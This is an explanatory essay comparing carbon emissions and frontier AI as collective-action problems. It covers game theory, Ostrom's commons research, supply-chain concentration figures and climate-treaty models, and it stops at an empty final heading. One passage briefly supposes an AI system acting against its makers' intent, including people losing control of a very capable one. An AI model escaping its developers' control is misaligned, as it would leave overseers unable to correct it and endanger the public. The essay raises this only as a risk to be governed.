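# Carbon emissions and frontier AI compared as collective-action problems

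## What is a collective-action problem?

In both climate change and the competition to build the most capable AI systems, an actor gains by pressing ahead, other people carry much of the risk, and restraint by one actor alone seems to achieve little. Billions of people and firms, in every economy, add to global warming by burning coal, oil and gas, while only a few companies, the frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies also depend on a few suppliers of specialised chips. Such a small group might find it easier to agree on limits, but it might also race harder, because each member has only a few rivals to watch, and it might have more power over the rules that governments write for it.

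A collective-action problem arises when each actor, following its own interest, helps produce an outcome that they all like less than one they could reach together. This can happen even if nobody is malicious or confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes such problems from failures of information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. The friends want the same thing and need only a phone call, whereas the actors in a collective-action problem have conflicting interests, at least as they see them.

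### Shared goods and the temptation not to pay

Economists classify goods by whether a provider can keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Shared resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
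| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club goods: theatres, private clubs |

Both tests are matters of degree. A road, for example, has room for everyone until rush hour. Most of the problems arise in the top row, because a provider who cannot keep people out cannot easily charge them.

A second source of trouble is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault. A buyer wants good brakes and may pay extra for them. A pedestrian has just as much at stake but takes no part in the sale, so a manufacturer that considers only its customers will spend too little on brakes. A coal plant's emissions are also an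 externality, but they affect everyone on Earth.

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others contribute to without contributing oneself. People are tempted to do it when their benefit depends mostly on what others contribute, when contributing takes more from them than it gives back, and when their contribution does little to move anyone else to contribute. A contribution can be money, effort, or restraint, such as burning less fuel. If everyone gives in to the temptation, nobody provides the good. The problem can then be at its worst even though nobody is free-riding, since there is no benefit to enjoy.

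Economists often study collective-action problems with a simple game. Suppose that five players have 10 coins each and can put them into a pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, regardless of who paid in. If everyone pays, each ends with 30 coins. If nobody does, each keeps 10. A player who holds back while the other four pay ends with 34, and a player who pays alone ends with 6. Holding back always leaves a player with 4 more coins than paying, whatever the others do, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. But if all five players follow it, each ends with 10 coins instead of 30.

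Collective-action problems are harder to solve when more people are involved. David Hume thought in 1739–40 that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand could not. The difficulty also depends on who counts as the actors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Among individuals the problem is worse, because people who are old and rich today will mostly escape the damage, which will fall on the young and the future poor. They would not themselves be better off if their whole generation had cut its emissions, so no bargain among them would make restraint worthwhile for them.

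### Two games, and two different remedies

The best-known model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences. The table scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with the first suspect's score first.

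| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Confessing is the dominant strategy because it scores 3 instead of 2 if the other suspect stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses. Both therefore confess and score 1 each, when they could have scored 2 each by staying silent. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing course alone. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, because a suspect who knows the other will stay silent still gains by confessing. A penalty of 2 points for confessing would be enough. Confessing would then score 1 if the other stays silent and −1 if the other confesses, while silence would still score 2 and 0, so silence would become the dominant strategy.

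The second model, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can settle for catching a hare alone. These payoffs come from *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **First hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, neither choice is dominant. Each hunter does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, a good one where both hunt stag and a poor one where both hunt hare. The hunters need assurance, because one who trusts the other to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare.

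Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare 1 + *p*, so stag is the better choice when *p* exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is worth 2*p* on average and confession 1 + 2*p*, so confession is always one point better, however much the suspects trust each other. A promise, a shared test or a look at the other side's plans can make cooperation the best choice in a stag hunt by raising *p*, but none of these changes the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

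Repeating the game can make cooperation possible. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a form of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the players did not settle into constant defection, as the theory predicted they would. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this proved nothing about a single round. He also described a strategy that can sustain cooperation when play has no fixed end, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. The threat of losing all future cooperation acts as the penalty.

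### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's evidence

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin published an article in *Science* about a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and adding a cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 worth of damage to the grass. The owner's share of the damage is 3, so he gains 7 and adds the cow. The other nine do the same. With ten more cows on the grass, each herdsman has earned 10 and lost 30. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Most of the article argued for coercive limits on childbearing, but people remember the pasture. "Tragedy of the commons" became the standard name for the overuse of a shared, depletable resource by users who each get the whole benefit of using more but bear only part of the damage.

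The pasture is only loosely a prisoner's dilemma with more players, though many writers treat it as one. If nobody grazes any cows, nobody has milk, so the herdsmen do best as a group at some moderate level of grazing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the model, a rule that kept every herdsman off the land would cut grazing too far. A tragedy of the commons is also narrower than a collective-action problem, because it requires a resource that use depletes.

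Many of Hardin's readers concluded that only an outside authority could save shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades testing this conclusion. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and coded the ones with enough detail, which covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. Three quarters of the fishing groups had made rules about who could fish where and how. A later comparison of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal again found that farmer-run systems did better than government-run ones.

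She then looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common. No particular rule did the trick everywhere, but broader regularities separated the survivors from the failures:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who gain more bear more of the cost.
- Most of the people who live under the rules have a say in changing them.
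- The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on one another.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers, with small bodies inside larger ones.

In 2009, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of these conditions, and two thirds supported them.

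Ostrom's laboratory work helps explain why. Eight anonymous players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less as more tokens went in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, but theory predicted that self-interest would drive the total to 64. Players who could not communicate put in even more. When players could talk face to face, their returns rose sharply, although their promises were not binding. Groups that could fine one another but not talk did less well, because they used fines so often that the fines cancelled out the gains. Groups that talked first and then chose their own penalties did best, reaching 90 per cent of the possible return after paying the fines.

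Weak outside enforcement can even do harm. In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game with villagers who lived off local forests. Villagers in five villages could talk between rounds. Those in five others had an official limit on harvesting and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and they harvested more than those who had only talked.

Hardin's account may still hold in some cases. Ostrom stressed that many groups had tried to cooperate and failed, and that people who do not know one another and cannot communicate behave much as the pessimistic models predict. She also found no group of harvesters that relied on Nash's unforgiving strategy. The groups that lasted used small penalties and constant monitoring. Her evidence of successful cooperation comes mostly from villages and inshore waters, where neighbours can notice and punish cheating. It applies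 to nations or rival companies only to the extent that they can observe one another and enforce penalties.

### Where frontier AI comes in

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. To train one, a developer runs vast quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the parameters little by little until the model performs well. Training requires chips, electricity, data, researchers and engineers who can manage a computation of that size, and enough money to pay for it all before the model brings in revenue.

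People fear several kinds of harm from frontier AI. A system may not do what its makers intended, and some researchers fear that people could lose control of a very capable one altogether. Someone may misuse a system, for instance to attack computer networks. Even a system that works as designed may displace large numbers of workers or draw armies into a conflict that nobody planned. Much of this harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

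Askell and colleagues, who all worked at the frontier developer OpenAI, argued from this that safety is a collective-action problem among the companies. Careful testing costs money and takes time, and the delay matters if the first company to market wins a lasting advantage. They granted that it may not, since latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. They named five things that would help companies cooperate: trust, a large gain if all cooperate, a large loss if none do, little harm to a company that is careful alone, and little gain for one that cheats. Each has a place in the payoff tables, and the last is the most revealing. If the lone confessor's score in the prisoner's dilemma drops from 3 to 1.5 and the other scores stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. Whether frontier developers need enforcement or only assurance therefore depends heavily on how much one gains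 by hurrying while the others are careful.

Writers on AI have not always drawn on this body of theory. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed the literature on AI and cooperation and found it poorly grounded in the social science of collective action. Their review appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and so predates the present commercial contest, but its main distinction still holds. In some AI problems, such as agreeing on common platforms, actors' interests conflict very little, while in others they directly oppose the group's. The review also distinguishes outcomes that depend on one actor's effort from those that depend on the combined efforts of many. It considers three remedies, according to a summary by their own institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*: government regulation,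 private markets and self-organisation of the kind Ostrom studied. The summary adds that de Neufville and Baum expect no single remedy to be enough. Much of the literature they cover concerns races, either between armies in the near term or towards far more general AI later on. They did not think a race dangerous in itself, and allowed that it might bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when an actor's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safety.

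## How concentrated are carbon emissions and frontier AI?

A fair comparison has to count the actors at each stage of both supply chains. The usual contrast between billions of emitters and a handful of AI companies compares different stages, because the emitters are people who burn fuel at the end of carbon's supply chain, while the companies train models well before anyone uses them.

### Carbon, from the oilfield to the household

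InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 80 per cent of the world's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement to the output of 166 active producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. It is the fullest count of fossil fuel companies and the latest edition of a database that the researcher Richard Heede first released in 2013.

The Carbon Majors database attributes to each producer the emissions from the fuel it sells as well as those from its own operations, so the exhaust of a car in Lagos may count towards Saudi Aramco's total. The compilers take a company's output of each fuel, mostly from its own reports, deduct an allowance for fuel that ends up in products that store the carbon, such as petrochemicals, and multiply the rest by the carbon that a unit of that fuel releases when it burns. At very roughly 0.4 tonnes of CO2 a barrel, a company that pumps 100 million barrels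 of oil in a year would be assigned about 40 million tonnes. The compilers then add what the company emits at its own sites, for example by flaring gas. To avoid counting a barrel twice, they leave out fuel that a company buys from others and resells. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the product.

By this method, Saudi Aramco, the largest producer, accounted for 4.3 per cent of the world's fossil CO2 in 2024. Coal India, China's CHN Energy and the National Iranian Oil Company came next, bringing the top four to 15.2 per cent. The top 20 producers accounted for 41.8 per cent, and the top 32 for more than half. The number needed to pass half has fallen from 38 five years earlier, and Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* gives 36 for 2023. Mergers explain some of the fall, but almost two thirds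 of the 32 also increased their emissions between 2023 and 2024.

Governments own 16 of the 20 biggest producers, and state-owned companies account for over half of global fossil CO2. The five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips, together account for only 5.5 per cent. State ownership means there are fewer independent decision-makers than companies. The database lists 31 Chinese companies, which together account for 22.8 per cent. If Beijing can direct them all, it is the largest single actor at this stage, with more than five times Aramco's share.

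Emissions are much more concentrated when counted by country. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of an annual international tally, China emits 32 per cent of the world's fossil CO2, the United States 13 per cent, India 8 per cent and the European Union 6 per cent. Together they emit 59 per cent, counting the EU as one actor, as climate negotiations do. Japan emits 2.5 per cent, and all other countries together emit 38 per cent. The shares change only slightly when other greenhouse gases are included. *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026) reports 29.5 per cent for China, 11.1 for the United States and 8.3 for India.

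Among individuals, the concentration of emissions depends on whether a tonne of CO2 is assigned to the person who buys a product or the person who owns the factory. The People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026* gives figures for both. By consumption, the richest 10 per cent of the world's people account for 47 per cent of emissions and the richest 1 per cent for 15 per cent. By ownership of private capital, the figures are 77 and 41 per cent. The poorest half account for 3 per cent of the emissions tied to private capital, according to the World Inequality Database (2025). These ownership figures cover only private capital, so they largely leave out the state-owned companies that dominate extraction.

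Carbon emissions are very unequal among individuals, and the shares of the rich look as lopsided as anything in AI. But the richest 10% of humanity is about 800 million people, and the richest 1% is about 80 million, so emissions are still spread across many people. The number of people matters more than the inequality in determining who could negotiate an agreement.

### AI, from the lithography machine to the model

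The AI supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the finest patterns generally need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*). In older, deep ultraviolet lithography, ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China (*ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*).

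ASML's customers include the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, puts Taiwan's TSMC at 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market, ahead of South Korea's Samsung (5.9), China's SMIC (5.4) and Taiwan's UMC (3.9). Together the four hold 87.7 per cent. These figures cover all foundry chips, including simple ones for televisions and power supplies, so they understate TSMC's share of the chips AI needs.

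International Business Times Australia (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at nearly 90 per cent. That is a weak source for an important number, but a rough check supports it. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that 79 per cent of TSMC's revenue from wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes chips) in the third quarter of 2026 came from its four most advanced generations, labelled 7 nanometres or smaller. TSMC has 72.5 per cent of the whole contract market, so these chips give it about 57 per cent of that market. Samsung and SMIC are the only other foundries with much business at this level. Even if they made only these chips, TSMC would have 57 of about 68 percentage points, or 83 per cent.

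Chip design is slightly less concentrated. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia, the largest of the five, gets about half of its data centre revenue from its four or five biggest customers, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

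Most of the chips go to a few American hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that could do the same number of operations per second. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million and Meta 2.25 million, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), so the four together own about two thirds. Epoch AI calculates that these four and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 per cent.

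OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts them among the best-resourced frontier developers, along with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. All five are American. China has several more companies that train strong models with far less compute, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Whether these count as frontier developers depends on how close to the highest capability a developer must come, so the total ranges from about five to perhaps ten.

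OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, advertising systems and research.

### Putting the stages side by side

Top-one and top-four shares are easy to read, but neither takes in the whole distribution. A common remedy is the effective number of actors. It is the number of equal-sized actors that would be as concentrated as the real, unequal ones. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the actors' shares, written as fractions, it equals

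1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared market shares gives 4 when four companies have a quarter of the market each (1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4). If one company has 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, the result is about 1.4, because the market is close to a monopoly.

For several stages, only the larger shares are known. Assuming that the smaller actors are either as big as the known shares allow or negligibly small gives a lower and an upper limit. The table's calculations use the figures above, so the results are only as accurate as those figures.

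| Stage | Largest actor | Largest four | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carbon** | | | |
| Fossil fuel and cement producers, 2024 | 4.3% (Saudi Aramco) | 15.2% | 60 to 95 |
| Countries, 2026, with the EU as one | 32% (China) | 59% | about 7 |
| People | negligible | negligible | many millions |
| **AI** | | | |
| EUV lithography machines, 2025 | 100% (ASML) | 100% | 1 |
| Contract chipmaking, all kinds, mid-2026 | 72.5% (TSMC) | 87.7% | about 2 |
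| Contract chipmaking, advanced, 2026 | 83 to 90% (TSMC) | nearly all | just over 1 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | large majority for the top five | a few |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | 25% (Google) | about 66% | about 8 |
| Frontier developers' use of all AI compute, end of 2025 | 10 to 15% (OpenAI) | under half for the top five | not meaningful |
| People who use AI | negligible | negligible | many millions |

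National carbon emissions are about as concentrated as ownership of AI compute, with an effective number of seven countries for emissions and eight companies for compute. Compute is much more concentrated when it is also counted by country, because the five largest owners are all American. The US government has authority over the companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, while China, the largest emitter, is responsible for 32 per cent of fossil CO2.

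Concentration differs more sharply among producers. Production at the start of the carbon supply chain is at least as spread out as it would be among 60 equal-sized producers, while one company makes almost all advanced chips and buys its most important machines from a single supplier.

### What the shares leave out

An emitter's share of emissions is also its share of the harm, because a tonne of CO2 has the same warming effect whoever emits it. The same is not true of compute. Google could use a quarter of the world's AI chips to rank advertisements and add very little danger, while a developer with 1 per cent could train a model that helps someone attack a power grid. The AI figures are therefore a much better guide to who can build the most capable systems than to how much risk each company creates.

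The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising businesses, and its cloud customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and notes that outside investors may own part of some data centres. OpenAI owns very few chips by this measure, although it uses more compute than most of the companies in the table own. Ownership still matters, because a cloud company that controls the chips may be able to refuse a customer.

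The 5 per cent estimate for Chinese companies leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export controls and computing time the companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The total stock is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so even several years of smuggling at that rate would add only one or two percentage points to China's share. Rented compute could add more, and is harder to track.

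CO2 builds up in the atmosphere, so past emissions still count. When InfluenceMap adds up emissions since the nineteenth century, Chevron and ExxonMobil rise to fourth and fifth, behind the former Soviet Union, China's coal industry before 2005, and Saudi Aramco. It takes 81 companies to account for half of all emissions since 1750. AI chips, in contrast, lose much of their value within a few years, and a company's share of compute can change quickly. Market shares don't show whether a lead in AI lasts longer than that, which depends on the prize for winning.

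Finally, a share does not show how easily others could replace the actor that holds it. If Saudi Aramco, with its 4 per cent share, stopped pumping, prices would jump and other producers would make up part of the difference. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so chipmakers would have no other supplier if it stopped shipping. This lack of alternatives is why governments have tried to use the chip supply chain as a choke point.

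### Few at the source, many at the tap

Fossil fuels and frontier AI both have far fewer producers than users. Thirty-two companies extract the fuel behind half of the world's fossil emissions, and billions of people burn it in engines, boilers and power stations, or buy goods that depend on it. Roughly five to ten companies train the most capable AI models, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

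An oil company cannot tell what drivers do with its petrol or take it back once it is sold, but an AI developer handles every request to its model as long as the model stays on its own servers. The developer can refuse a user or withdraw the model, so it remains a single point of control even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

Developers of open-weight models give up that control when they publish the trained parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, alter it and run it without asking. Unlike petrol, which burns only once, the parameters can be copied without limit, and no one can recall the copies. Running a large model still takes chips, but many organisations can get them. Organisations other than the five best-resourced frontier developers already have most AI compute, and the big cloud companies host open-weight models for their customers.

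Falling costs gradually let more companies train models. Costs fall as chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in five years, well within reach of a university or a medium-sized company. The leading companies would have moved on by then, so the number of developers at the frontier could stay small while the number able to reach any particular dangerous capability kept growing. The number of frontier developers matters for harms that depend on being ahead of everyone else, but for harms that need only a certain level of capability, such as help in making a weapon, the relevant number is how many developers have passed that level.

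The contrast between billions of emitters and a handful of AI developers therefore holds only in part. It is weakest among users, who are enormously numerous in both cases, and modest among states, since a few governments could account for most of the total in either case. It is strong in production, where AI depends on one maker of EUV machines, one dominant chipmaker and perhaps ten developers, while no four fossil fuel producers together control even a sixth of emissions. Even there, only the newest models are limited to a handful of developers, and AI becomes more like carbon each time a developer releases a model openly or others learn to reproduce one cheaply.

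## Is climate change a tragedy of the commons?

Climate change resembles Hardin's pasture, with a tonne of carbon dioxide in place of the cow and, in place of the grass, the amount of CO2 that the atmosphere can still take before warming passes some limit. Everyone shares that allowance and every tonne uses some of it up, so emissions fit the definition of a tragedy of the commons. But political scientists disagree about whether governments fail to cut emissions for the same reason that Hardin's herdsmen add cows.

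### The abatement game

Economists usually count abatement, meaning the emissions a country avoids. In a simple model, each of *N* countries decides whether to cut one unit of emissions. The cut costs that country *c*, and the reduced warming is worth *b* to every country, including the one that made the cut. National and global interests conflict when *c* lies between *b* and *N* times *b*, because the cut then costs the country more than it gains but less than the whole world gains. For example, with ten countries, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 2, a country that cuts has a net loss of 8, while the world as a whole has a net gain of 10.

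| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 |

Cutting emissions leaves a country 8 worse off in every row. Yet each country gets 10 if all ten cut and nothing if none do.

Some countries may suffer more from warming than others. One cut costs 10 and prevents 20 worth of damage worldwide, so a country that bears a share *s* of the damage gains 20*s* from its own cut. With an equal share of 10 per cent, it gains 2 and is 8 worse off if it cuts alone. With 30 per cent, it gains 6 and is 4 worse off. Above 50 per cent, its gain exceeds the cost. A country with 60 per cent of the damage would gain 12, so it would cut whatever the others did, and the other nine would share a benefit of 8 at no cost.

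Real countries can also choose how much to cut, starting with the cheapest options. A self-interested government keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost as much as the damage it spares that country. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) shows that if such countries differ only in population, each sets a carbon price, a charge on every tonne emitted, in proportion to its population. If a tonne did $200 of damage worldwide, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would charge about $36, and Sweden, with 0.13 per cent, would charge 26 cents.

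### Why strong treaties stay small

A binding contract would solve the game, since a fine of more than 8 for failing to cut would make cutting the better choice. Courts can enforce contracts between firms, but no court can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore lasts only if its members find it in their own interest to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties meet this condition. In his main model, a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself.

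Barrett's report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements*, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each unit of abatement is worth 10 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because beyond that another unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so two members cut 80 units each, three cut 120 each, and so on.

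| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Suppose four countries have signed a treaty. Each member gets 5,600, but a member that leaves gets 6,200 as an outsider to the remaining three, so it leaves. In a three-country treaty, each member gets 4,600 and would get the same as an outsider to a treaty of two, so it has no reason to leave. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves 12 per cent of the possible gain.

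The only penalty for a country that leaves a treaty is that the remaining members then cut their emissions less. A country that leaves a treaty of four saves 3,000 in costs and loses 2,400 in benefits, while one that leaves a treaty of all ten saves 19,800 and loses 7,200.

In this version, a stable treaty has three members however many countries there are. Barrett's formulas imply that such a treaty would achieve 24 per cent of the possible gain in a world of seven equal countries, about the effective number of emitting countries today, and 0.03 per cent in a world of 200 equal countries. With other cost and benefit curves, a stable treaty can include anything from no countries to all of them, but large treaties form only where cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

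*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) traces this pattern to the threats that hold a treaty together. In a repeated game, Nash's unforgiving strategy could in principle sustain cooperation among any number of countries, provided they care enough about the future. Barrett objected that diplomats would meet and talk, and that after one country deserted, the others might prefer to keep cutting emissions because stopping would hurt them too. The threat to stop is believable only if the remaining countries have nothing to gain by continuing to cut.

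In the ten-country game with *c* = 10 and *b* = 2, if one country leaves the full group, the other nine still get 8 each by continuing to cooperate, so leaving carries little risk. If one country leaves a group of six, the remaining five get nothing by continuing. If they then stop, the country that left loses its payoff of 2, so the group of six is stable. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *b*, keeping the cost at 10.

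| Benefit of one cut to each country | Gain if all ten cut | Largest group that holds | Gain that group achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| 4 | 300 | 3 | 90 |
| 6 | 500 | 2 | 100 |

When cooperation is barely worthwhile, it stops being worthwhile if one country leaves, so all ten stay. When each cut is worth 6 to every country, two countries gain by cutting on their own, and the other eight can benefit without cutting. The pair achieves more than all ten did in the first row, but leaves 400 in possible gains unrealized.

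These results depend on the assumption that members cooperate fully or not at all. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) assume that members cooperate only in part, and find that a treaty can start small and grow large. Their model also has a trade-off between narrow, demanding agreements that last and broad, undemanding ones that do not last.

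A treaty can also include its own penalties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) points out that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such deterrent. But Barrett doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to hold a climate treaty together would be credible or legitimate.

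### Do governments behave like free-riders?

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argued that the evidence for the free-riding account was weak compared with its influence. They took the account to imply that governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a treaty to deter free-riding. Using statistics, archives and interviews with political insiders, they found that governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, with or without such a treaty. The history of the Kyoto Protocol fits this view. The United States, then the largest emitter, rejected the protocol in 2001, but the European Union still opened its carbon market in 2005.

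Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict is domestic, between those who gain and those who lose when an economy gives up fossil fuels. Suppose that closing a coalfield costs 10,000 miners and shareholders $50,000 each and saves 50 million other people $20 each. The gains total $1 billion and the losses $500 million. But the miners and shareholders will organise and lobby, and hardly anyone else will notice. The result depends on which side has more power over the government, and policy in other countries matters much less. There is also a collective-action problem among the 50 million, who would each rather leave the campaigning to somebody else.

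Kennard and Schnakenberg's *Comment* (2023), published in the same journal, objects that standard models of collective action imply neither matching nor inaction, so the tests provide no evidence about free-riding. Barrett's ten-country example supports this objection. Without a treaty, each country still cuts 40 units out of self-interest, whether the others cut 40 or 400. Free-riding means cutting 40 when 400 would be best for everyone. The example therefore predicts that a government will make some cuts on its own, regardless of what its neighbours do. The lack of matching is evidence against theories in which governments already sustain cooperation by retaliating against those who cheat, but a government can be tempted to free-ride without any such arrangement.

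Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their reading of the record in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. If the free-riding account is compatible with both action and inaction, its defenders need some other prediction that could turn out to be false.

One such prediction is that larger countries will have higher carbon prices. Schmidt and colleagues compared countries' average carbon prices in 2020, weighted by the emissions each price covered, with their shares of the world's population. Larger countries did not have higher prices, even after allowing for income per person, projected climate damage and other differences. Sweden's carbon tax is more than $100 a tonne, compared with the 26 cents predicted in the example above.

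The test uses only carbon prices, so it misses emissions cuts that governments make through subsidies, standards or bans. Small countries may also set a price jointly, as EU members do through their carbon market, which could hide an effect of country size. Even so, the result is hard to explain if each government weighs only the climate damage to its own people.

Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey by Kornek and colleagues of experts from the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel. The experts rated opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, as the most important obstacle to climate policy. They called free-riding "extremely" or "very" important less often than most other obstacles.

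Voters do not seem to insist that other countries match their own country's emissions cuts. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2013), Tingley and Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same, but more support for economic sanctions against polluters. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran experiments in ten large emitters and found that a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad only when the pledge was unconditional.

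Countries' pledges are harder to interpret. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, compares the cuts countries have pledged with forecasts of what they would otherwise emit. It finds that the rest of the world has pledged, in total, between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much as the United States, with the highest ratio at mid-century. But the rest of the world now emits about eight times as much greenhouse gas as the United States, so a ratio of 2.5 would mean cuts less than a third as deep as America's, as a share of current emissions. Pledges are also easier to make than cuts, and the ratio does not show whether the American pledge led other countries to pledge more.

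This evidence counts heavily against free-riding as the main reason some countries do more than others, but it is weaker evidence about why nearly all of them do too little. If a tonne of emissions does $200 of harm worldwide and a country bears 10 per cent of it, that country's own interest justifies a carbon price of $20. If it charges only $5, domestic politics has to explain the gap between $5 and $20, but indifference to harm abroad could explain the gap between $20 and $200. A government that overcame domestic opposition might therefore still face the free-rider problem.

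### When clean power costs less

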